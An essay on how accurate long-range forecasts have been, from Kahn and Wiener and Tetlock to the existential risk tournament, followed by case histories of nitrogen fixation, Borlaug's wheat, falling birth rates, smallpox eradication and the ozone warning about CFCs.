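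Hines, a professional futurist, was surprised by the low score and re-marked the list himself. He judged 49 percent correct and another 25 percent close, so the low score does not seem to be due to an unusually strict panel.

The 45 percent score is hard to judge because nobody in 1967 asked other informed people to assess the same hundred items. A physicist of the time might have considered lasers likely and hibernation implausible. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is easier to show. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser points out that they followed the hundred with a list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If the hundred were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener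 must have given each of them better than an 83 percent chance.

Earlier forecasters did about as well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the field being predicted made no difference. Hit rates again varied by field, from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for the most accurately predicted field, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter.

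Albright wondered whether computing had been made more predictable by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster can extend a trend that steady without knowing how engineers will keep it going. Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data did not show why. A steady trend does not guarantee accurate forecasts, since official forecasters kept overestimating the future cost of solar power while it fell year after year.

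Even in computing, forecasters with a high hit rate can miss something large. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, writes that Kahn and Wiener did not anticipate miniaturisation, or processing cheap enough for people to own computers instead of using terminals connected to a giant central machine. Their list did include home computers that would run the household, so they had part of the idea, but a company that had planned for terminals would have built the wrong product. People can misjudge even a technology that already exists. Odlyzko, in *The Manifold Problems of Technology Forecasting*, gives the example of mobile telephony, whose success surprised some of its promoters.

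### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched for studies that scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned very little from these studies.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964 somebody predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Some forecasters were precise but chose a quantity that nobody measured in the year they predicted it for. Hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, which are needed to judge calibration. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50 percent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 percent sure.

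The results also usually had no baseline for comparison. A forecaster who predicts only that the population will grow will have a good record, so a fair test compares the forecasts with those of another method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions. And the forecasters had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, not even the sponsors of the most prominent studies ever checked how accurate the forecasts were.

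He commissioned a study of his own, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), in which Mullins set out to verify at least 400 forecasts. He found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quotes Fye and colleagues as concluding that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. That claim depends on knowing how often a random guess would succeed. This is easy to work out when the question is which of two parties will win an election, but nobody knows the chance that a random guess about the future would include satellite television. Muehlhauser did not find Fye and colleagues' estimate of that chance convincing, and the comparison probably deserves little weight.

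### Science-fiction writers and futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had defended unplanned progress in the 2014 conversation, used a simpler method to check the forecasts of people who had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like advanced AI. He wanted people who weren't remembered just for guessing right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who were famous for their stories and had also written a lot of non-fiction about the future.

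*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) assesses the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research firm Arb spent about eight weeks collecting their essays and books and paying contractors to score the hundreds of predictions it found. It published the spreadsheet and, Karnofsky reported, offered readers five dollars for each cell they got it to correct. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, Karnofsky (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". He took this as mild encouragement for people who forecast AI, because they put far more work into it than Asimov did: they survey hundreds of researchers, state probabilities and practise judging their own confidence. He granted that nobody knows how much this helps.

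The software engineer Dan Luu gave a harsher assessment in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Luu, 2022), which graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and Patrick Dixon, the best of them, at 10 percent. They all did so badly that Luu had to add people he remembered as good predictors for comparison, which he admits may have biased the results.

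Luu blames poor predictions on a habit of applying one big idea to everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not speeding up. Luu found that the better predictors knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes. This seems to conflict with Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference, but Luu picked his experts partly because he remembered them being right.

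According to Linch (2022), who summarised the post for effective altruists, Luu was arguing directly against Karnofsky and Arb and thought the poor record also counted against current efforts to predict the far future.

The published scores look like this.

| Forecasts | Marked by | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 1890–1940 | Wise | under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Albright's panel | about 45% |
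| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Hines | 49% |
| Kurzweil | Peter Diamandis | 86% |
| Kurzweil, same list | Luu | 7% |
| Kaku | Luu | 3% |
| Bryan Caplan, an economist | Luu | 100% |

Caplan had a perfect score mainly because he bet against other people's rash predictions. Hit rates favor cautious forecasters, so someone who always predicted that nothing much would happen could match his score for years.

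The two scores for Kurzweil come from the same list of predictions, so at least one marker must have been very generous or very strict. Vague forecasts make such gaps possible. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 20 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 50 could go either way. The forecaster scores 70 percent if the marker counts the vague ones as right, 20 percent if the marker counts them as wrong, and 40 percent if the marker leaves them out. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked him wrong, which one of the first commenters on Karnofsky's post called debatable. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if one astronaut is enough, but wrong if he meant tourist trips to the Moon.

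Karnofsky and Luu also chose different kinds of forecasters, which explains some of the remaining difference between their results. Karnofsky wanted thoughtful writers, while Luu's list contained people who make a living from exciting predictions. Each could be right about the people they chose. Neither measured how many of the century's major developments anyone saw coming.

### Forecasts of slow political change

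The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions first. From the 1980s he asked political experts questions such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, with answers that covered every possibility. He could therefore compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that picked at random. Most of the forecasts in his 2005 book looked no more than five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance for longer-range forecasts, but Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly better than chance. People nonetheless often cite the book as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

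In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders run, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts reached further ahead, on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage.

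Some expert knowledge does remain useful for decades. But on questions such as whether a country's borders will change, a person who always predicts no change is right most of the time. In 1988 that prediction would have been right almost everywhere except in the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which were the important cases. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead, and a 25-year record shows at most that such forecasts are probably worse.

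### The existential risk tournament

Nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction after the event, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, looked for an indirect test. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, estimated the chance of various disasters, argued with each other and revised their estimates. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

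The organisers had also asked about events in the next few years, hoping to learn whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. More accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than less accurate ones. The results therefore gave no reason to prefer the 6 percent estimate to the 1 percent estimate, or the reverse.

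Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was again substantially underestimating progress.

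These misses should not be counted as fully separate errors, because the AI questions all depended on the same rapid improvement, and a forecaster who misjudged it would get most of them wrong. They still give some reason to doubt that good forecasters will provide timely warning, since the superforecasters had the better general record but gave the Olympiad result the lower probability. Expecting slow change works well when forecasting borders and defence budgets, but it can mislead people badly when a field speeds up.

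### Foreseeing a danger, a remedy and a date

To avert a catastrophe, a planner may need to know that the danger exists, what could stop it, and how long there is to act. People can be good at judging one of these and bad at the others, which a single hit rate doesn't show.

A danger is usually an effect of some change, and Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. But a warning can be useful without being exact. Muehlhauser lists a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. The forecast was wrong by a strict standard, but a government that had believed it would have understood the danger very well.

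Remedies that depend on a discovery seem harder to foresee in detail. Roosevelt's experts overlooked antibiotics even though penicillin was already in the scientific literature. Often, though, a planner needs only a general expectation that a remedy will turn up, like that of the chemists screening compounds. The scorings sort forecasts by field, method and how far ahead they look, but they don't measure how often such general expectations come true, which would be the most useful figure for people who rely on them.

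Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Although these errors cancel out on average, a forecast that puts a flood too late can still leave a town unprotected. If engineers plan to finish a levee in the year they expect the river to rise, and their forecasts are too late as often as too early, the water will arrive before the levee is finished about half the time.

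## Food, population and smallpox: three histories followed step by step

A scored forecast shows whether someone predicted a development, but not what anyone did about it. Learning that requires following a single danger in chronological order and recording who foresaw it, who tried to remedy it, and what surprised them. Political scientists call this process tracing. It is good for correcting mistakes about the order of events, since a chemist who started work in 1895 can't have been responding to a warning from 1898.

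The method is much weaker at showing what would have happened otherwise. If a famous man calls for an invention and somebody produces it eleven years later, the sequence of events looks the same whether the inventor was answering the call or had never heard of it. The starting point matters too, because a historian who opens with the speech has already given the speaker part of the credit. People also tend to write about dangers that were averted, as these three were, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often that happens.

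### Crookes's warning about wheat

In September 1898, the chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat-eating nations were in "deadly peril" of running out of bread. He was speaking in Bristol, in his *Address of the President before the British Association*.

Crookes counted 516.5 million bread-eaters and estimated how much more land each wheat-growing country could plough. Together they could add about 100 million acres. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, this extra land would feed the growing population until 1931. After that, farmers would have to get more from each acre, and wheat needs nitrogen to grow. At Rothamsted, an English research station, a field sown for thirteen years without manure had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre. Over the next thirteen years, with sodium nitrate and other minerals, it averaged 36.4. Crookes calculated that about 23 pounds of nitrate produced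 one extra bushel.

Raising the world average to 20 bushels would therefore take 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Chile, the only large supplier, exported 1.2 million tons a year. Its deposits would last fifty years, on a generous estimate, at a million tons a year, but only about four years at the rate Crookes wanted.

The air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can't use the gas until it has been "fixed", or combined with other elements into a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. Crookes told chemists to learn how to do this on an industrial scale. He proposed burning nitrogen in an electric arc, as he had demonstrated in 1892. He estimated that with cheap power from Niagara Falls, nitrate made this way would cost no more than £5 a ton, against £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

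Crookes named a danger, a date and a remedy, and we can check all three. The date was wrong, since the world harvested a record wheat crop in 1931. Roots of Progress, a newsletter that champions technology, attributes the record mainly to extra acreage, which Crookes had thought unlikely. Neither he nor his critics had foreseen that tractors and drought-resistant varieties would make poorer land worth ploughing.

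The danger was also narrower than he made it sound. He worried about wheat, which he considered the proper food of what he called "the great Caucasian race", and gave little weight to the possibility that hungry Europeans would eat more rye or maize. A wheat shortage would have been expensive and unpleasant, but it needn't have caused mass starvation. His concern about fertiliser was better founded, because farmers did depend on a mineral that would run out.

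### Who was already working on nitrogen

*Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) finds that people had recognised the limited South American supply as an obstacle by the 1880s, well before the Bristol speech. Some of the searches that led to a substitute had also begun, though fertiliser was not always the reason.

Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*, gives the example of the German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro. In 1895 they were looking for a better way to make cyanide, which mining companies used to extract gold. They found that compounds called carbides absorb nitrogen when heated. Frank's son and a colleague did not suggest using one of the products, calcium cyanamide, as a fertiliser until 1901. By 1914 factories around the world were making 120,000 tons of it a year.

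A Norwegian team took up the electric arc. In 1903 the physicist Kristian Birkeland met the engineer Samuel Eyde at a dinner party, and Eyde said he wanted the most powerful artificial lightning possible. Birkeland had been building an electromagnetic cannon, and a huge short circuit during a test may have given him the idea for their furnace. Their factory reached full commercial production in 1907. They used essentially the method Crookes had recommended, and his influence is easier to see here than elsewhere. But Travis traces the line of research through Crookes's laboratory work and that of Lord Rayleigh, who had suggested the industrial use of arcs in 1897, so Crookes's experiments may have mattered more than his prediction.

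Fritz Haber, whose process eventually displaced both of these, began working on the problem in 1904 because two brothers at a Vienna chemical company asked him to. They wanted to know whether nitrogen would combine with oxygen in an arc, or directly with hydrogen to make ammonia. Haber got only a trace of ammonia, about 0.005 percent, and decided that arcs were more promising.

An argument brought Haber back to the problem. In 1906 the physical chemist Walther Nernst announced that, according to his new theory of heat, even Haber's tiny yield was too high. Nernst had run his own experiments under pressure, so Haber repeated his under pressure too, to defend his numbers. They held up, and pressure turned out to be the way to get much more ammonia. In the preface to Johnson's book, the Nobel laureate Gerhard Ertl writes that Haber could not have succeeded without this controversy, which is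 consistent with the order of events but can't be proved.

### From a bench to a factory

BASF, a German dye company, had been trying to fix nitrogen since about 1900 because it wanted new products and expected fixed nitrogen to be very profitable. It hired Haber as a consultant in 1908, largely for his knowledge of electric arcs, though the agreement also covered ammonia. In July 1909 he and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated an apparatus less than a metre high to BASF's men. A bolt failed on the first day, and Carl Bosch, the company's nitrogen specialist, went home before the apparatus worked. It then produced liquid ammonia at about 200 times atmospheric pressure.

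Bosch then had to build it at full size. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) reports that the first two large steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Hydrogen, which had seemed harmless, had seeped into the hot steel, stripped out its carbon and left it brittle. His team had suspected nitrogen. No material they tried was fully satisfactory, so Bosch stopped trying to keep hydrogen out. He lined the tube with soft steel, which let the gas through slowly, and drilled holes in the strong outer jacket so that the gas could escape before it did any damage.

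Another problem was the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction. Haber's best was osmium, but the world had only a few kilograms of it. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch tested one mixture after another until he found that iron with small additions of other substances worked well. Over the years, his team ran about 20,000 tests. They could expect to find a good catalyst without knowing in advance which it would be, much like chemists screening compounds against a disease.

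The works at Oppau opened in September 1913 and produced twenty tons of ammonia a day for fertiliser. According to Travis, the process supplied 4,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany consumed that year, less than 2 percent.

The war made synthetic ammonia a large industry. Explosives need nitric acid, which Germany made from Chilean nitrate, and the Royal Navy cut off the supply from December 1914. Within weeks the German government agreed to give BASF six million marks to expand. It later subsidised a second, larger works at Leuna, and by the end of the war the two sites were making 650 tons a day. Travis thinks that without the war, synthetic ammonia might have remained one novel process among many. That may be too strong, since BASF had already raised output at Oppau and had been confident enough to drop its own arc furnaces. But growth would surely have been slower in peacetime.

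The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had partly anticipated the military use in 1903, when he warned that a country unable to import nitrate would hardly be able to fight. If we start from his warning instead of Crookes's, the ammonia works look like a planned response to a blockade, with cheap bread as a side effect.

### Would it have happened without the speech?

In 1905 the chemist Otto Witt repeated Crookes's warning in Berlin to an audience that included BASF's managing director. By then, though, BASF had been working on the problem for five years, Frank and Caro for ten, and Haber had his commission from Vienna. Synthetic ammonia would probably have arrived at about the same time without Crookes's speech in Bristol. The price of nitrate gave companies a reason to look for a substitute, much as Julian Simon's theory of scarcity predicts, and military demand later gave them another.

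Even Haber's contribution looks smaller when compared with the alternative. By the end of the war, German factories were making almost 600,000 tons of cyanamide a year, so the world already had another way to fix nitrogen. That method needed far more electricity than Haber's, and food would have cost more if the world had relied on it.

Johnson reports an estimate that 30 to 50 percent of people alive today depend on synthetic ammonia for their food. The estimate measures how much we now rely on the industry. It is sometimes used to count the lives that Haber saved or that Crookes predicted would be saved, but such a count would require knowing how well the other processes could have been made to work over the following century. The industry also let Germany keep making shells after the blockade began, and nobody has a good way to weigh the deaths those shells caused against the food the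 industry made possible.

### Malthus's model

According to Roots of Progress, one of Crookes's critics complained that people had heard plenty of such discussions since Malthus. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population multiplies by a constant factor, while the food supply grows by at most a constant amount.

Suppose there is just enough food for everyone today. Every 25 years, the population doubles and the annual harvest grows by an amount equal to today's. After a century there are 16 times as many people and 5 times as much food. After two centuries the figures are 256 and 9. Hunger, disease or fewer births must hold the population down long before then. In this model, better harvests also bring no lasting gain, because the population grows until everyone is as poor as before.

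Malthus's logic is sound, but ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on ancient historian Bret Devereaux's blog, argues that his premises were wrong. Malthus was writing just as Britain entered the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates fall later. Populations grow very fast in between. Every society that has gone through the transition has done so only once, but Malthus took its period of fastest growth to be the permanent condition of mankind.

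Earlier populations grew so slowly that something usually intervened before they reached the limit of their land. In Devereaux's account, this could be a new farming technique, an invasion or a plague. Only the farming technique is a remedy, so the fact that a society never reached Malthus's ceiling is not always a reason for optimism.

Food production also departed from the linear growth Malthus had assumed. He could not have known about the ammonia plant at Oppau, but he might have allowed for changes in farming. His model had no place for new methods, so it was bound to fail once they arrived.

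### *The Population Bomb* and the wheat that already existed

In the 1960s world population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year, a rate that doubles the population in thirty years. The rapid growth Malthus had described was now happening on a world scale. Medicine had cut deaths, especially among children, but births in most poor countries had not yet fallen.

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who was not credited on the cover, wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968. It opens by saying that the battle to feed humanity is over and that hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Another book of the time, *Famine 1975!* by William and Paul Paddock, recommended that the United States stop sending food to countries the Paddocks considered beyond saving, including India and Egypt.

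The Ehrlichs may have been right about crash programmes. Breeding a new crop takes many years, so somebody who started in 1968 would have had little to offer by 1975. But the Rockefeller Foundation had started in 1943, when it set up a programme with the Mexican government to improve the country's farming. Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist, joined the following year and took over the work on wheat.

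Borlaug's first target was stem rust, a fungus that could destroy a whole harvest. A few plants in an infected field would sometimes survive, so his team crossed survivors by hand, tested tens of thousands of varieties and kept the best. To save time, he grew two generations a year at two sites far apart, one in the cool highlands and one in the north-western desert. Several of his superiors thought this was bad practice. The growing seasons at the two sites had different day lengths, and only plants that could tolerate the difference did well at both. The result was wheat that would grow at almost any latitude. Borlaug had not been looking for this trait, but it later allowed farmers to plant the wheat in Asia.

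The new wheat responded so well to fertiliser that it grew tall, became top-heavy and fell over. Borlaug solved this by crossing it with a short-stemmed Japanese variety that an American agricultural adviser had sent home after the war. A kilogram of nitrogen added 20 to 25 kilograms of grain to the short wheat, compared with 10 for the old tall wheat. By 1968 Mexican yields had risen from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500, according to Roots of Progress. India, which imported the seed in bulk from 1966, raised its wheat harvest from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

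This was a planned response, though the foundation began with hunger in Mexico in mind. In 1951 its advisers drew up a strategy for the "world food problem", partly because they thought hungry countries would turn communist. The wheat also depended on cheap nitrogen, which Borlaug's team had not supplied. His seeds and Bosch's factories, like the hypothetical vaccine and refrigerator, worked much better together than apart, and much of the credit therefore belongs to both jointly.

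### How many people the wheat saved

Borlaug is usually credited with saving hundreds of millions of people from famine, which implies that the Ehrlichs were right about what would have happened without him. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin tested something close to this in a 2003 paper in *Science*, which used an economic model to simulate the years 1960 to 2000 without the new crop varieties. In the simulation, yields in poor countries were about a fifth lower, world crop prices were 35 to 66 percent higher, and people in poor countries ate 13 to 14 percent fewer calories.

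That would have been a terrible loss, and many children who were already underfed would have died. But in the model, hundreds of millions don't suddenly starve, because higher prices lead farmers elsewhere to grow more, as in Simon's theory. The result depends on how strongly the modellers assume farmers respond, but it still seems a better guide than the round number, which has no comparable calculation behind it.

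Famines in Bangladesh and Ethiopia did kill hundreds of thousands of people in the 1970s, perhaps more than a million. The economist Amartya Sen showed that they happened less because food was lacking than because people could no longer afford it. Growing more wheat was of limited help to a labourer who had lost his wages in a flood.

### The fall in birth rates

Women had about five children each, on average, in the mid-1960s and now have fewer than two and a half. In the long run this decline matters more than higher wheat yields, since plant breeders can't keep doubling yields every thirty years. Borlaug himself warned about the "Population Monster" in his 1970 Nobel lecture.

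The fall in birth rates came too late to explain why the 1970s went better than the Ehrlichs expected. Roots of Progress calculates its effect in India, where births fell from 42.9 per thousand people in 1960 to 32.6 in 1990. If the rate had stayed at its 1960 level, India would have had 956 million people in 1990 instead of 865 million, a difference of about 10 percent. The difference in 1975 would have been smaller.

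Governments, foundations and the United Nations spent heavily on family planning programmes to lower birth rates, so at least part of the fall was deliberate. Researchers disagree about how large a part. John Bongaarts and two colleagues estimated in 1990 that without the programmes, women in developing countries would have had an average of 5.4 children in the early 1980s instead of 4.2. Lant Pritchett replied in 1994 that this gave the programmes too much credit. He found that the number of children women said they wanted accounted statistically for about 90 percent of the variation between countries in how many they had. Governments also tend to set up good programmes where people are already asking for contraception, so comparing countries can overstate the programmes' effect.

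The best evidence comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers in about half of its villages visited women at home to offer contraceptives and, later, other care for mothers and children. The remaining villages had only the ordinary government services. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz compared 141 villages and found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 percent lower in the visited villages, and that the gap lasted until 1996. But fertility also fell a great deal in the other villages. The trial is good evidence that a well-run programme lowers fertility, but it can't show what would have happened with no programme anywhere, because the comparison villages still had the government's.

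Grant Miller and Kimberly Babiarz reviewed studies of this kind in 2016. Where researchers found a significant effect, the programmes accounted for between 4 and 20 percent of the fall in fertility. If that held worldwide, which is a rough assumption, the programmes would account for about 0.1 to 0.5 of the fall of 2.5 births per woman. Bongaarts's figure implies a much larger share. The trials probably deserve more weight because they have comparison groups, though they may not capture how a national campaign changes everyone's idea of a normal family.

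Most of the remaining fall in fertility seems to have come from changes that people wanted for other reasons. Parents have fewer children when those children are likely to survive, and women who have been to school also have fewer. Fertility fell in Brazil even though it had no major national family-planning programme. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that births dropped faster in places that could receive the Globo network. Its soap operas, made to attract viewers, were full of glamorous women with one child or none.

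The Ehrlichs did not anticipate this development. It was less of a surprise to demographers, some of whom had described the transition before 1950. Anyone could see that births had fallen in Europe and might fall elsewhere. ACOUP suggests that many people ignored this quite well-founded expectation because they thought the change happened only in white populations.

Losing his bet with Simon about metal prices only cost Ehrlich money, but governments that acted on the same mistaken fears did far more damage. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise every man who had three or more children. In the mid-1970s India sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, and many states withheld water, electricity or ration cards from those who refused. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, after its birth rate had already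 fallen by more than half in a decade.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was already killing people, so nobody had to forecast it. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, although doctors had known since Edward Jenner's experiments in 1796 that vaccination prevented it. Rich countries had eliminated it through vaccination. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate it worldwide, but then gave the work very little money.

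In 1966 WHO's member states agreed, by a margin of two votes, to pay for an intensified ten-year programme starting in January 1967. Smallpox was then still spreading in about thirty countries. Governments reported some 130,000 cases in 1967, but WHO later estimated the true number at 10 to 15 million, with about two million deaths.

Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the programme, planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each country's population. A figure of that size makes sense because if a patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, and four of those five are immune, he infects only one, and the number of cases stops growing. The plan also told health workers to look for outbreaks and contain them, though most people expected this to matter mainly at the end, once mass vaccination had made cases rare.

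The surprise came in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, a few weeks before the official start. William Foege, an American doctor with a US-funded campaign in the region, heard of an outbreak and did not have enough vaccine for everyone nearby. He asked missionaries, who talked to one another by radio every evening, to send runners to nearby villages and report any cases. His team vaccinated the people in the affected villages and used the rest of their vaccine where they thought the virus would spread next, based on where people had relatives and went to market.

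The outbreak died out within weeks. Foege's team used the same approach across the region, and by mid-1967 they could find no more smallpox there, although fewer than half the people had been vaccinated.

The same arithmetic explains why it worked. If each patient has five contacts who could catch the disease, and teams protect nine in ten of these contacts in time, each patient will infect half a person on average. The outbreak then shrinks, even if few people in the rest of the country are immune. The method only works for a disease that makes this possible. Smallpox does because patients rarely infect anyone before they are visibly ill, the rash is hard to mistake, and the vaccine usually works even a few days after exposure.

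Smallpox was hardest to eradicate in India, which had vaccinated on an enormous scale for years and still reported around 188,000 cases in 1974. By then it had switched to sending workers from house to house to find patients and vaccinate the people around them. India's last case was in May 1975. The last person anywhere to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A year later the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

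The intensified programme cost about $300 million. Roughly a third of the money came from abroad and the rest from the countries where smallpox was spreading. The total is about $150 for each person the disease killed in 1967 alone.

This seems to have been only partly luck. Vaccinating around outbreaks was not a new idea. Henderson's own plan included it, and in the late nineteenth century the English city of Leicester, where many people refused vaccination, had controlled smallpox by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The shortage made Foege rely on vaccinating around outbreaks alone, and so he found that this could largely control smallpox by itself. Somebody else might have found this out a few years later, because researchers in Pakistan and southern India were also learning that smallpox spread more slowly than described in textbooks.

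It is harder to imagine eradication without the programme. A lucky discovery in 1966 could have cleared smallpox from one part of Nigeria, but travellers would soon have brought it back. Ending the disease with Foege's improvised method required an organisation working in every affected country. Of these cases, smallpox best supports planning, because the virus kept killing people in those countries until someone ran such a campaign.

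Even so, a plan's success also depends on the disease it targets. WHO had launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with more money and better political support than the smallpox campaign. Its planners foresaw the danger from malaria and targeted it as directly as Henderson targeted smallpox, but WHO abandoned the worldwide goal in 1969. Mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, parasites had become resistant to the main drug, and people can carry malaria without looking ill.

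The food shortage and the fall in births have separate rows in the table because different people worked on them, with very different degrees of success.

| Case | Did anyone foresee the danger? | Did those who produced the remedy aim at it? | What surprised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Yes, from the 1880s | Partly; they also wanted profit, and later explosives | Haber's quarrel pointed to high pressure, and hydrogen ruined Bosch's steel |
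| Food in the 1970s | Yes | Yes, from 1943 | Borlaug's wheat would grow at almost any latitude |
| Population growth | Yes | Mostly not; family planning probably explains a minor share | Families chose to have fewer children sooner than the Ehrlichs expected |
| Smallpox | It was already killing people | Yes | Vaccinating fewer than half the people could stop it |

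## Ozone, acid rain and solar power: models of what would have happened otherwise

Case histories don't show what would have happened otherwise. Researchers sometimes estimate this with a model, as Evenson and Gollin did for the new crop varieties.

For the town on the river, an engineer would start with a computer model of the river and levee as they are. She would feed in twenty years of rainfall records and check that the model floods the streets that really flooded. Then she would delete the levee and run the same twenty years again. She would compare the two runs with each other rather than with the historical record, because every model has errors, and errors that affect both runs tend to cancel out.

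She also has to assume something about the townspeople. The run without the levee floods 3,000 houses because she assumed people would have built that many on an unprotected flood plain and stayed there after the first flood. They might have moved uphill, or a later council might have built the levee ten years late. She can test her equations for water against real floods, but she can't test her assumption about people this way because the unprotected town never existed.

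### The warning about CFCs

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans. They aren't flammable or poisonous, and they react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere.

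The American chemist Sherwood Rowland explained in his 1995 Nobel lecture how he came to worry about CFCs. He started from a discovery by James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector and found that the air contained roughly as much of one CFC as companies had ever made. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that the gas posed no conceivable hazard.

Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina asked where the gas would end up. Since nothing destroys it lower down, it slowly drifts into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and releases chlorine atoms. They warned in *Nature* in 1974 that the chlorine would then destroy ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

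1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

People responded to the danger before anyone had seen any damage. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs as propellants. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

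Modellers at the time expected the world to lose a few percent of its ozone over many decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had dropped by more than a third in about ten years. A NASA satellite had measured the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in stable compounds that do little harm. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles turn those compounds into a form that sunlight easily breaks up. When the sun returns in spring, a great deal of chlorine starts destroying ozone at once. Molina and Rowland had been right about the danger, but nobody had foreseen that it would arrive so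 early or over Antarctica.

### The treaty and the substitutes

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay.

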